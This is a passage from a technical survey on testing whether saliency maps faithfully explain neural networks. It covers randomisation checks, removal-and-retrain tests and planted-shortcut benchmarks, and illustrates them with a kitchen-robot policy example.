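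Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same problem in a wider family of methods, which assign a relevance score to the output and divide it among the units of each layer in turn, working backwards and using their own rules instead of derivatives. Several of these methods, including common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), pass back only positive contributions. Each step then multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries, and after many such steps the scores tend to end up in the same proportions, whatever they were at the start.

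Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one third to the other. If all the relevance starts on the class "cup", the shares are 67 and 33 per cent after one layer, and 50.2 and 49.8 per cent after five. Starting from "bowl" swaps these figures, so the map hardly depends on the class it is supposed to explain.

Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class on 200 images. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods with this problem, against 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. DeepLIFT was the only modified method in their experiments that did not have the problem, because its rule lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When they removed this mixing, DeepLIFT failed as well. PatternAttribution, which applies the idea of the Pattern method unit by unit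 inside a network, also failed. So a technique designed to give no credit to noise-cancelling features may still fail to show which class the network predicted.

They also confirmed a bug in the 2018 code that had kept the guided maps identical when the early layers were randomised, so Adebayo and colleagues' pictures made the failure look worse than it was. The bug may partly explain one of these pictures, an X-ray whose guided map looks the same for a trained network and a completely random one. The maps' insensitivity to the last layers is real, since Sixt and colleagues found it with their own code.

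*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps more favourably, as showing the input information that a network uses in its decision but not how much each part matters. Even on this view, a map of the kitchen might mark both the cup and the bowl because the network detects both, without showing which one determines how the gripper moves.

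### When a random network marks the right place

Each MNIST image contains only a digit. If a random network responds to whatever stands out from the background, its saliency map will mark the digit, and so will a correct map of a trained network. The two maps would then match even if the saliency method were perfect. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, call this confounding by the task and argue that it may also affect ImageNet, where the labelled object usually sits alone in the centre.

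Researchers designed tasks for which a trained network should rely on different parts of an image than a random one. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of a digit with probability one half and trained a network to detect the deletion. For an intact digit, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. In another task, each image contained a digit and either a rectangle, a circle or nothing else. One network was trained to identify the digit and another to identify which shape, if any, had been added. Both reached 99 per cent accuracy, and the guided backpropagation maps highlighted the object each network had been trained to identify.

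For photographs, Yona and Greenfeld put two small ImageNet pictures side by side. One came from a group of five classes, including espresso and banana, and the other from a second group, including baboon and payphone. The pair's label was always the class of the picture from the first group. They fine-tuned a pretrained network to about 77 per cent accuracy. The guided maps covered both pictures for a random network and for the pretrained network before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the maps marked the espresso and left the baboon dark.

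This evidence consists of example maps that readers judge by eye, but it refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. It is also compatible with Nie and colleagues' account, because fine-tuning could have taught the convolutional layers to filter out baboons, and guided maps reflect what those layers filter out. Guided maps could still mislead when a network's early layers respond to both objects and its last layers choose between them. Yona and Greenfeld instead suspect that their version of the test is too weak to help anyone choose between methods, because plain gradients pass it too.

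### Noise, signs and the order of the layers

Other objections concern the measurement. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, defended integrated gradients against an early version of the experiments. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients give these pixels a score of exactly zero whatever the weights are. When the scores are ranked by absolute value, the black pixels therefore come last in every map, which pushes the rank correlation between any two maps of the same image towards 1.

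When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the maps of the trained and the randomised network fell to about 0.4, roughly the correlation between two copies of the image multiplied by different random numbers. When they kept the signs of the scores, it fell to zero. This shows that integrated gradients depends on the network's weights. But people often look at maps of absolute values, which can look unchanged even when the signed scores are uncorrelated.

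Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a puzzle. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP scored badly on randomisation but clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients on a removal test, which measures how the output changes when an experimenter blurs the highlighted regions. They trace part of the conflict to SSIM, which contains the factor

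$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between matching patches of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance near zero and therefore an SSIM near zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, so part of their good score may have nothing to do with sensitivity to the weights.

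The rest of the conflict comes from randomising layers from the output down. If a network's lower layers don't respond to the kitchen wall, randomising the layers above can't make the network respond to it, so a faithful map leaves the wall dark before and after. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential after randomisation. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, if one group of units is ten times as active as another of equal size, the chance that random weights let the weaker group contribute more is only about 3 per cent. And many networks, such as ResNets, have skip connections that carry signals around a layer unchanged. Randomising one layer of a ResNet left its class scores strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

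Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the model's behaviour does. They advise using the test only to establish whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest that randomising from the input upwards might be more informative, because it removes the strongly activated features first.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Their "smooth" version randomises from the input upwards and averages each map over about 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, so that a method gains less from being noisy. Gradient methods did worse under it, and guided backpropagation scarcely moved. Their "efficient" version abandons similarity altogether. It randomises the whole network and measures the relative rise in the entropy $\xi$ of the map's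 scores, which is higher when the scores spread more evenly over their range:

$$q=\frac{\xi(\text{map after})-\xi(\text{map before})}{\xi(\text{map before})}.$$

The efficient version ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient, reversing the 2018 order. The higher rank may not reflect greater faithfulness, however. Nie and colleagues found that guided maps recover the whole image in a random network but only parts of it in a trained one, and recovering more of the image could by itself raise the entropy.

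Hedström and colleagues also checked how consistently the three versions of the test behave under small and large disturbances, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In each of 16 combinations of dataset, network and methods, one of the repaired versions beat the original, sometimes only slightly, but the best score was only 0.74. In some settings, maps of random numbers ranked above Grad-CAM or LRP. The maps from every real method changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so all the methods pass if the only requirement is that the map depends on the weights.

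*Playing the network backward* (2026) drops SSIM, citing the criticism by Binder and colleagues, and uses rank correlation to compare maps before and after randomising every layer. On VGG-16, a version of LRP kept more of its original ranking than any other method tested, with a correlation of 0.34.

### Transformers

Nearly all of this work used convolutional networks, whereas most vision-language-action models are transformers. The recent tests on transformers are smaller and mostly appear in papers that introduce a new method. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised the attention modules of a small vision transformer from the top down and presents pictures in which its maps degrade. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) did the same with a transformer designed to be interpretable, and measured low correlations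 between the maps before and after randomisation. Both methods pass, but both tests use the top-down order that Binder and colleagues criticise, and neither result applies to other methods. *HiLRP* (2026) evaluated 14 methods on 10 architectures and found no earlier method reliable on all families of vision transformer.

A test on policies is closer to the robot's case. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studies networks that plan delivery routes one stop at a time. It alters the stop with the highest saliency score and counts how often the policy's next decision changes. For trained policies, the decision changed about half the time. This was at least 3.5 times the rate with random weights for policies that encode the stops as a graph, but only 1.7 times for one built on attention. The paper concludes that part of the attention model's saliency comes from its architecture, not its training.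 The attention model's maps passed the test, but an engineer would be partly wrong to assume that the policy had learned to use every bright stop.

### Passing and failing

Failing a randomisation test counts against a saliency method only for the kind of task tested, and only if randomisation changed what the network does. Guided backpropagation's failure on ordinary ImageNet photographs meets both conditions, because scrambling the last layer ruins the predictions but leaves the map intact. The method is therefore unsuitable for explaining why a network chose one class over another on such images, even though it works on Yona and Greenfeld's pairs.

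Passing a randomisation test shows much less than failing one. A procedure that used a network's weights to seed a random-number generator and displayed the resulting noise would pass both of the 2018 tests with excellent scores, because the noise would change whenever the weights did. In the kitchen example, scrambling the bowl policy's weights would send the gripper to a useless spot, and a map that had wrongly marked the cup might well change too. The engineer needs to distinguish the bowl policy from a cup policy that behaves identically in every demonstration, and comparing either policy with a scrambled network does not do that.

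## Removal tests: does the output change when highlighted regions go?

Attribution methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. An experimenter can choose between methods with a removal test, which involves removing the highlighted regions from the image and checking whether the model's output changes.

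### Deletion and insertion curves

The best-known removal tests are deletion and insertion, which *RISE* introduced alongside its random-mask method. Deletion removes an image's pixels or patches a few at a time, starting with those scored highest in the map, and records the model's output after each step. If the map correctly ranks what matters to the model, the output falls early. The deletion score is the area under the curve of output against the fraction removed, so a low score is good. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring parts first, so a high score is good.

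For an image of $N$ patches, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the deletion score as

$$\text{del}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x^{(k)}\big),$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image with its $k$ highest-scoring patches replaced. The insertion score is the same average over images that show only the top $k$ patches.

Suppose a kitchen robot chooses among a few discrete actions, and its policy gives "reach for the cup" a probability of 0.8. The camera image has four patches, which show the cup, the bowl, the counter and the wall. Covering the bowl lowers the probability by 0.4, covering the cup lowers it by 0.2, and covering the counter or the wall doesn't change it. If these effects are additive, covering all four patches lowers the probability to 0.2.

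One map ranks the patches bowl, cup, counter, wall, and another ranks them cup, counter, wall, bowl. In a random order, each patch is equally likely to be removed at any step, so each step accounts for, on average, a quarter of the total drop of 0.6.

| Order | Probability after 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl first | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
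| Cup first, bowl last | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random, on average | 0.65, 0.5, 0.35, 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.575 |

The map that starts with the cup does worse than random on both scores, because it puts the patch with the largest effect last. A deletion score means little without a random baseline, because the range of possible scores depends on the image and on how the patches are covered. In this example, every order ends at 0.2, and no order of the four patches can score below 0.25 or above 0.6.

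Deletion and insertion can also favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that deletion scores improved as its maps became sharper, while insertion scores improved as they became more spread out, because a spread-out map restores more of the secondary information early on. The paper prefers deletion because deletion's first steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion begins with an image unlike anything in the training data.

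### Localisation scores

If a person draws a box around the cup, the pointing game reverses the ranking of the two kitchen maps, because only the cup-first map has its brightest patch inside the box.

Other localisation scores use more of the map than its brightest point. The energy-based pointing game measures the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside the annotated region. Intersection over union compares that region with the part of the map above a brightness threshold. All of these scores measure plausibility, because a person decided which region counts as correct.

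Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, report both localisation and removal scores, and warn that a map can do well on one and badly on the other. Their own method, a relative of Grad-CAM, shows how this can happen. It keeps only the few strongest patterns in the gradient, which by their own theorem makes the map a worse guide to how the class score responds to small changes inside the network. Yet the map matched tumours in brain scans more closely. The share of its brightness on the tumour was 2.19 times the tumour's share of the image, compared with 2.02 when they kept the whole gradient.

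Localisation scores are still useful once there is other evidence that a map is faithful. A faithful map that repeatedly fails to highlight the cup is a sign that the policy relies on something else.

### The unnatural-input problem

Removal tests have a serious weakness. Covering part of an image with a black square makes it unlike any image in the training data, and that difference alone may change the output.

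In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, correctly classified 76.68 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, and the original network's accuracy fell mostly because it had not been trained on such images.

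If removing random pixels makes a network fail, removing highlighted pixels will too, so even a poor map can produce a steep deletion curve. The filler used for missing pixels may also introduce new evidence. *RISE* notes that a classifier could mistake an oval piece of a photograph, restored onto a plain background, for a balloon. It therefore uses a blurred background for insertion. For deletion it uses a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred area from its surroundings.

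The problem gets worse if someone designs maps to score well. Schinagl and colleagues train a network to produce maps with the best possible deletion and insertion scores. On a vision transformer, its maps scored 0.12 for deletion (lower is better) after a short refinement on each image, against 0.29 for Grad-CAM. They warn that if the training ranked single pixels, the network could learn to produce fine-grained artefacts that exploit the classifier's weaknesses. They rank larger regions to reduce this risk, and accept that the scores remain proxies that depend on what fills the removed regions. A low deletion score can mean either that a map highlights the evidence for "goldfish" or that removing the regions it highlights is an efficient way to confuse the classifier.

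### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues address this by retraining the model after the removal, a procedure they call ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered training images. Because the new network has learned from images with these replacements, if its accuracy is still low, the removed pixels probably held information that the remaining ones do not.

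They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75 per cent of the features and started on the informative ones.

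They then applied the test to 18 variants of attribution methods on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each condition. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random removal at any level, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, did not help. Two variants of it did far better than random. One averages the squares of those maps, and the other takes their variance.

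These results are weaker evidence about faithfulness than they seem, because ROAR tests a different model from the one the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original model found the removed pixels informative. If accuracy does not drop, the pixels may have been useless, or the image may contain the same information elsewhere. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR measures which inputs matter to a model's accuracy, not which ones matter to a particular prediction.

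Suppose an engineer has a correct map of the kitchen robot's bowl policy and erases the bowl from every demonstration. The retrained policy learns to find the cup and reproduces every action perfectly, so the map scores badly on ROAR. If the engineer erases the cup instead, the retrained policy uses the bowl and again reproduces every action. Hooker and colleagues expect performance to drop suddenly once all the redundant inputs are gone. That drop would show that the cup and the bowl hold the information, but not which of them the original policy used.

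ROAR also seems to reward smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed, while Grad-CAM did well. The paper suggests that Grad-CAM's smoothness may have helped, and smoothing the maps from the paper's own method raised their scores to a similar level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) proves that a map can score better under ROAR while carrying less information about the model. It also finds that simple processing that doesn't use the model often improves the score by making maps blurrier.

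### Filling the gaps without revealing the mask

Retraining also creates a new problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the erased regions. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so the experimenter erases it. The retrained network can still tell the side from the position of the erased region, so its accuracy stays high and the test wrongly gives the map a low score.

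They describe the leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels are gone, and $x'$ the filled-in image. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third cancels the second if the mask is hard to recognise in the filled-in image. If the removed pixels are filled with a constant colour, the mask is easy to recognise, so the third term is close to zero and cancels almost none of the second.

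Rong and colleagues measured the leak by training a network on the masks alone. With masks from one attribution method, it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images. A random mask contains no information about the class, so the leak may help explain why gradients and integrated gradients did worse than random removal under ROAR.

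Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all of them together. It also adds a little random noise to hide the regular pattern. The filled area looks like a smooth patch that blends into its surroundings.

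Rong and colleagues compared how eight attribution methods ranked when the most important pixels were removed first and when the least important were removed first. When they filled the removed pixels with a constant colour and retrained the model, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. With the new filling, it was 0.61. They also found that rankings with and without retraining became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, so they dropped the retraining. One evaluation then took about 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

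ROAD skips the retraining, so it tests the original model, which is a major advantage for anyone who has to approve that model. But the main evidence for it is that different versions of the test agree more often, and they could agree on a wrong ranking. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found the bias towards blurry maps in ROAD as well. The filling also works best when the removed pixels are scattered. If the whole bowl is removed, the filling is a smudge of averaged counter colours, which may still look unfamiliar to the policy.

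### Fine-tuning on masked images

A third approach prepares the model for missing pixels in general. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model on images with random pixels or patches removed, up to a fixed share $\beta$ of the image. Because the removed regions don't depend on any saliency map, they can't leak information about what a map highlights, and the same fine-tuned copy works for every attribution method.

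The test removes a random part of the highlighted region, limited to the amount of removal the copy was trained on. If a map highlights $s$ of an image's $n$ pixels and the experimenter wants to remove a fraction $\alpha$ of the highlighted ones, the test removes $\alpha s$ pixels or the training limit, $\beta n$, whichever is smaller. With 10,000 pixels, 4,000 of them highlighted, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, it removes 1,000 pixels instead of 2,000. The score is the resulting drop in accuracy.

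To check their test, Zheng and colleagues took maps from a standard method and replaced increasing proportions of them with noise, expecting the less noisy maps to rank higher. They scored each test from −1 for the exact reverse of the expected order to 1 for a perfect match. When they removed the pixels marked as important, their test scored 0.60 for Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100, another collection of small photographs. Plain removal scored −0.81 and ROAR −0.99, so both tended to rank noisier maps higher. On a set of small ImageNet pictures, the new test scored 1.00, plain removal 0.97 and ROAR −0.63. When they removed the unimportant pixels instead, every test produced the expected order.

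The check assumes that the original map is good, since adding noise to a map that is already wrong may not make it less faithful. It is still strong evidence against ROAR, because a test that ranks pure noise above a Grad-CAM map is hard to defend unless the map is less faithful than noise.

F-Fidelity still tests a copy of the model, and fine-tuning can change what the copy relies on. Some random masks will hide the bowl and leave the cup visible. To keep producing the right action, a copy of the bowl policy would then have to learn to use the cup, and testing it could show a dependence on the cup that the original policy never had. This is less likely if the masks remove scattered pixels, because the bowl stays recognisable.

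Developers can avoid the mismatch by deploying the fine-tuned model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this for language models. It includes masked words in fine-tuning, so that masked text is a normal input for the deployed model, and reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets. The developer has to plan for this before training ends, so the method doesn't help with a model that is already in use.

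### How reliable the scores are

Removal scores can depend heavily on the details of the test, even when the model and maps stay the same. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) trained one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and evaluated four attribution methods, with an edge detector for comparison. They removed up to 100 pixels per image in order of importance, replacing them with either the average colour or random colours.

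The gradient multiplied by the input ranked first when removed pixels were replaced with the average colour, and SHAP ranked first when they were replaced with random colours. Removing the least important pixels first reversed the order of the methods and put the edge detector among the best, although its maps don't depend on the network. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that this is because the edge detector gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and painting over these removes little information. Painting over an edge with the average colour doesn't remove the edge, because it leaves a line with a different contrast.

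They also asked whether a test ranks the methods in the same order on every image. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters,

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means random ones. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and this included the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently. Without it, the highest was 0.37.

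The average scores over the 10,000 test images were very precise, so a published table of averages can look conclusive even though the method that is best on average is often not the best on a given image. This is a problem for an engineer who wants to know whether the map of one robot failure is right. The study covers only one small network and does not claim that every removal test is this unreliable. Rong and colleagues' later results suggest that better filling would remove some of the conflict between the two orders, but they do not show that rankings become consistent from image to image.

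### Four ways of removing patches from breast scans

Transformers allow a patch to be removed without being filled in. Attention masking blocks the patch inside the network, so no other patch receives information from it. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared attention masking with three kinds of filling on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They used 116 of their 1,022 single-breast scans for testing.

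Poolpol and colleagues evaluated seven attribution methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout use only attention weights. Grad-SAM, GMAR and Gradient Attention Rollout combine attention weights with gradients. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM combine gradients with the network's internal features, and HiResCAM does so cell by cell instead of averaging the gradients first. The researchers removed patches in steps of 5 per cent and recorded the model's confidence. They filled the removed patches with black, white or the darkest value in each scan. Black and white were well outside the range of brightness in the test scans.

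The two attention-only methods don't explain a particular class, so the comparison of fillings covers the other five. The table gives deletion scores for four of those five and for a random order.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
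| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black filling, Grad-CAM is barely distinguishable from a random order, scoring 0.347 against 0.355 with overlapping confidence intervals. With attention masking, the difference is clear, at 0.336 against 0.512. Most of this change comes from the rise in the random score, which suggests that black patches reduce the model's confidence wherever they are. HiResCAM does slightly worse than random with black filling and clearly better with attention masking, so a researcher's judgment of it would depend entirely on the removal method.

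Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout are the top two methods under every kind of removal, but their order varies. When regions are removed by attention masking, the two tie over the whole curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout leads over the first 30 per cent of removals, with 0.110 against Grad-CAM's 0.117. Poolpol and colleagues regard attention masking as the most principled option. It avoids strange brightness values, although a network trained on complete scans may not be used to missing patches either.

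They also tested whether methods that explain a particular class have an unfair advantage over plain attention weights. When they averaged each gradient-based method's maps over all three classes, Grad-CAM's deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. Last-layer attention scored 0.407 and attention rollout 0.413. So attention weights identified patches that affect the model's confidence, and much of Grad-CAM's lead came from targeting a specific class.

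The classifier was right on only 57 per cent of the test scans. Poolpol and colleagues rightly argue that a map should be faithful to a model however good the model is, but they accept that the methods may rank differently on a stronger one. The effect of the filling seems less likely to depend on the model's weakness, because Hooker and colleagues found a similar effect in a much more accurate classifier.

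In a malignant case, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, and Grad-CAM's was more diffuse than the rest. All the sharper methods except Gradient Attention Rollout did worse than Grad-CAM in the removal tests, though a doctor choosing by eye might well have preferred one of the sharper maps.

### Removing the bowl and moving it

A removal test can tell the bowl policy from the cup policy, which a randomisation test cannot do. Covering the bowl should change where the bowl policy sends the gripper but not affect the cup policy. To check that the covering itself doesn't disrupt the policy, the engineer can cover an equally large patch of wall in the same way.

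Removing the bowl still doesn't show what happens when the bowl moves. One policy might locate the bowl and reach to its right for the cup. Another might use the bowl only to recognize that the robot is in the right kitchen, and then reach for the cup itself. Both could fail when the bowl disappears, but only the first would miss the cup when somebody slides the bowl along the counter. Researchers have applied masking to robot policies, but to distinguish cases like these they have to change the scene itself, just as experiments on game-playing agents alter the game's underlying state.

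## Planted shortcuts: tests where the true cue is known

To check whether a saliency map is right, an experimenter needs another way to know what the model relies on. One way is to plant a shortcut, a cue in the training data that reveals the label. The experimenter trains a model on these data, changes the cue to confirm that the model uses it, and then checks whether the map marks it. For the kitchen robot, the experimenter would record demonstrations in which the bowl's position alone determines where the arm reaches. After training, they would slide the bowl to confirm that the policy follows it, and then compute the map.

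### Making sure that the model uses the cue

Confirming what a model uses is harder than it seems. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed photographs of birds on sky backgrounds and dogs on bamboo forest backgrounds, then trained a small convolutional network to tell the animals apart. When they showed it the backgrounds alone, it named the animal paired with that background 97 per cent of the time. They took this to mean that a correct saliency map should mark only the background.

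Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on the same data and found that it was also highly accurate when given only the animals. The model could classify an image from either the background or the dog, so a map that marked the dog was not necessarily wrong.

Their own design makes everything except the planted cue useless. They collected photographs of similar bird species, kept each label with probability $r$ and swapped it otherwise, and then added an artefact, such as a watermark, to every image with the new positive label. With $r=0.5$ the label is a coin toss, so the bird itself reveals nothing. A model that ignored the artefact would be right half the time on average, and its chance of scoring at least 95 per cent on 200 test images would be

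$$\sum_{n=190}^{200}\binom{200}{n}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{200}\approx 1.5\times10^{-44}.$$

Any model that does this well must be using the artefact. The model may also use the artefact's absence, since an image without a watermark belongs to the negative class. Zhou and colleagues therefore count the whole area where the artefact could appear as correct, even in images that lack it.

A more direct check is to add the cue to images that don't have it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, take images that the model does not assign to class $j$, add the cue that accompanied class $j$ in training, and compute how often the prediction switches:

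$$P\big[\text{prediction with cue}=j \;\big|\; \text{prediction without cue}\neq j\big].$$

The models studied score above 0.85, while the normal models used for comparison score below 0.1 for every cue and class. A high score means that the cue usually outweighs everything else in the image, which is stronger evidence than accuracy on empty backgrounds.

### Artefacts in bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues score a map by the share of its total that falls in the correct region, as the energy-based pointing game does. In their test, the correct region is one the model must be using, rather than one a person expects it to use. They trained 100 image classifiers, each with one of five artefacts: a blurred margin, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of random pixels or a watermark. About 70 of the classifiers passed 95 per cent accuracy, and their maps should have scored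 close to 1.

None of the five attribution methods consistently came close to a correct map. SHAP did best, placing on average 69 per cent of its total attribution in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. A uniform map would have placed 40 per cent there and a correct one 100 per cent, so SHAP achieved less than half of the possible improvement over an uninformative map. The methods often marked a watermark's location better when the watermark was present than when its absence determined the answer, so a map of a negative prediction could be especially misleading.

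The maps also mostly failed to reflect how the models changed during training. As a model's accuracy rises, it must rely more on the artefact, but only SHAP with watermarks showed a clear matching rise in the share. SHAP's success with watermarks depended on the size of the lettering. Zhou and colleagues point out that people need maps most for the artefacts they are least likely to notice.

In a similar test of attention weights, researchers randomly labelled beer reviews as positive or negative. They then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A recurrent network with an attention layer learned to tell the two apart with over 97 per cent accuracy, which it could do only by using these words. The words made up 7.9 per cent of the text and received 8.6 per cent of the attention, so the attention map gave almost no hint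 that they decided the answer.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before anyone relies on a map. In a dry run, a team trains a similar model that is guaranteed to use a known feature, then checks that the chosen method finds it. A robotics team could use a sticker planted on the counter as the known feature.

### Rules that combine several objects

A model may also rely on several things at once. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduced a benchmark called SMERF to test this. Each image is a black 64-by-64-pixel square that can contain the letter A or B, a large box and a small box, all in random places, which gives 12 combinations of objects. A rule assigns a label to each combination, and a network learns the rule from examples. Kim and colleagues then test the network on new images of every combination. Many combinations differ in only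 one object, so if the network is nearly perfect on all of them, we know how its output changes when that object is added or removed.

Two of the seven rules are simple. In one, the label depends only on the large box, and in the other, it depends only on the letter. Of the five complex rules, one gives a positive label only when both boxes are present, and four are conditional. For example, under one conditional rule, the small box decides the label if the large box is present, and the letter decides it otherwise. A map succeeds if more than half of its total saliency lies on the objects that the rule uses.

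Most methods succeeded on average under the simple rules, but gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation were among those that did not. Only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded on every combination of objects for both simple rules. Adding an irrelevant object generally reduced the relevant object's share of the map's total, even though the network did not use the added object.

Guided backpropagation's poor result is surprising because it picked out the right object in Yona and Greenfeld's planted tests. The scoring may explain the difference. Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye, whereas SMERF adds up every score, so a faint haze over the background counts against a map even if a viewer barely notices it.

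The methods did much worse on the complex rules. One variant of LRP succeeded on every combination for the rule that requires both boxes, but no other method did so for any complex rule, and many maps put more weight on irrelevant objects than on relevant ones. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods overall, marked essentially every object under every rule, so a user could not have told from its maps which rule a network followed.

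Some of this drop may come from how SMERF defines a correct map. Under the conditional rule above, an image with the letter A and the large box but not the small one has the label 0. Because the boxes determine this label, SMERF treats the large box as relevant and the letter as irrelevant. But erasing the large box doesn't change the label, because the label then depends on the letter, and an A also gives 0. Erasing the letter doesn't change it either. The same rule could be written to check the letter first, so that an image with an A has the label 1 only when both boxes are present. The network's outputs fit both versions, so we can't tell from them whether a map should mark the letter.

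The rule that requires both boxes does not have this ambiguity when both are present, because erasing either one changes the label. Every method except the LRP variant still failed on at least one combination there, so the ambiguity does not explain all the failures.

When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, each method's worst scores fell far below 0.5, even for the simple rules. They regard SMERF results as a rough, optimistic upper bound on how well a method would perform in more complicated real settings.

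### Shapes on a noisy background

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) places four-block figures, shaped like a T or an L, on backgrounds of independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. In the linear task, either a T is added near one corner or an L near the opposite one, and the network has to tell which. The second task multiplies the figure into the background instead of adding it. In the third, the figure can appear anywhere, rotated by any multiple of 90 degrees. The fourth shows both figures, each either brighter or darker than its surroundings, and the class depends on whether the two match, so neither figure alone is enough to determine it.

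Smoothing the noise makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a network can use pixels beside a figure as suppressors, which cancel the background underneath it. Clark and colleagues count any credit a map gives these pixels as an error. They tested 16 attribution methods with three kinds of network, and scored each map by the share of its total credit that fell on the figures and by how far the credit would have to move across the image to match the figures.

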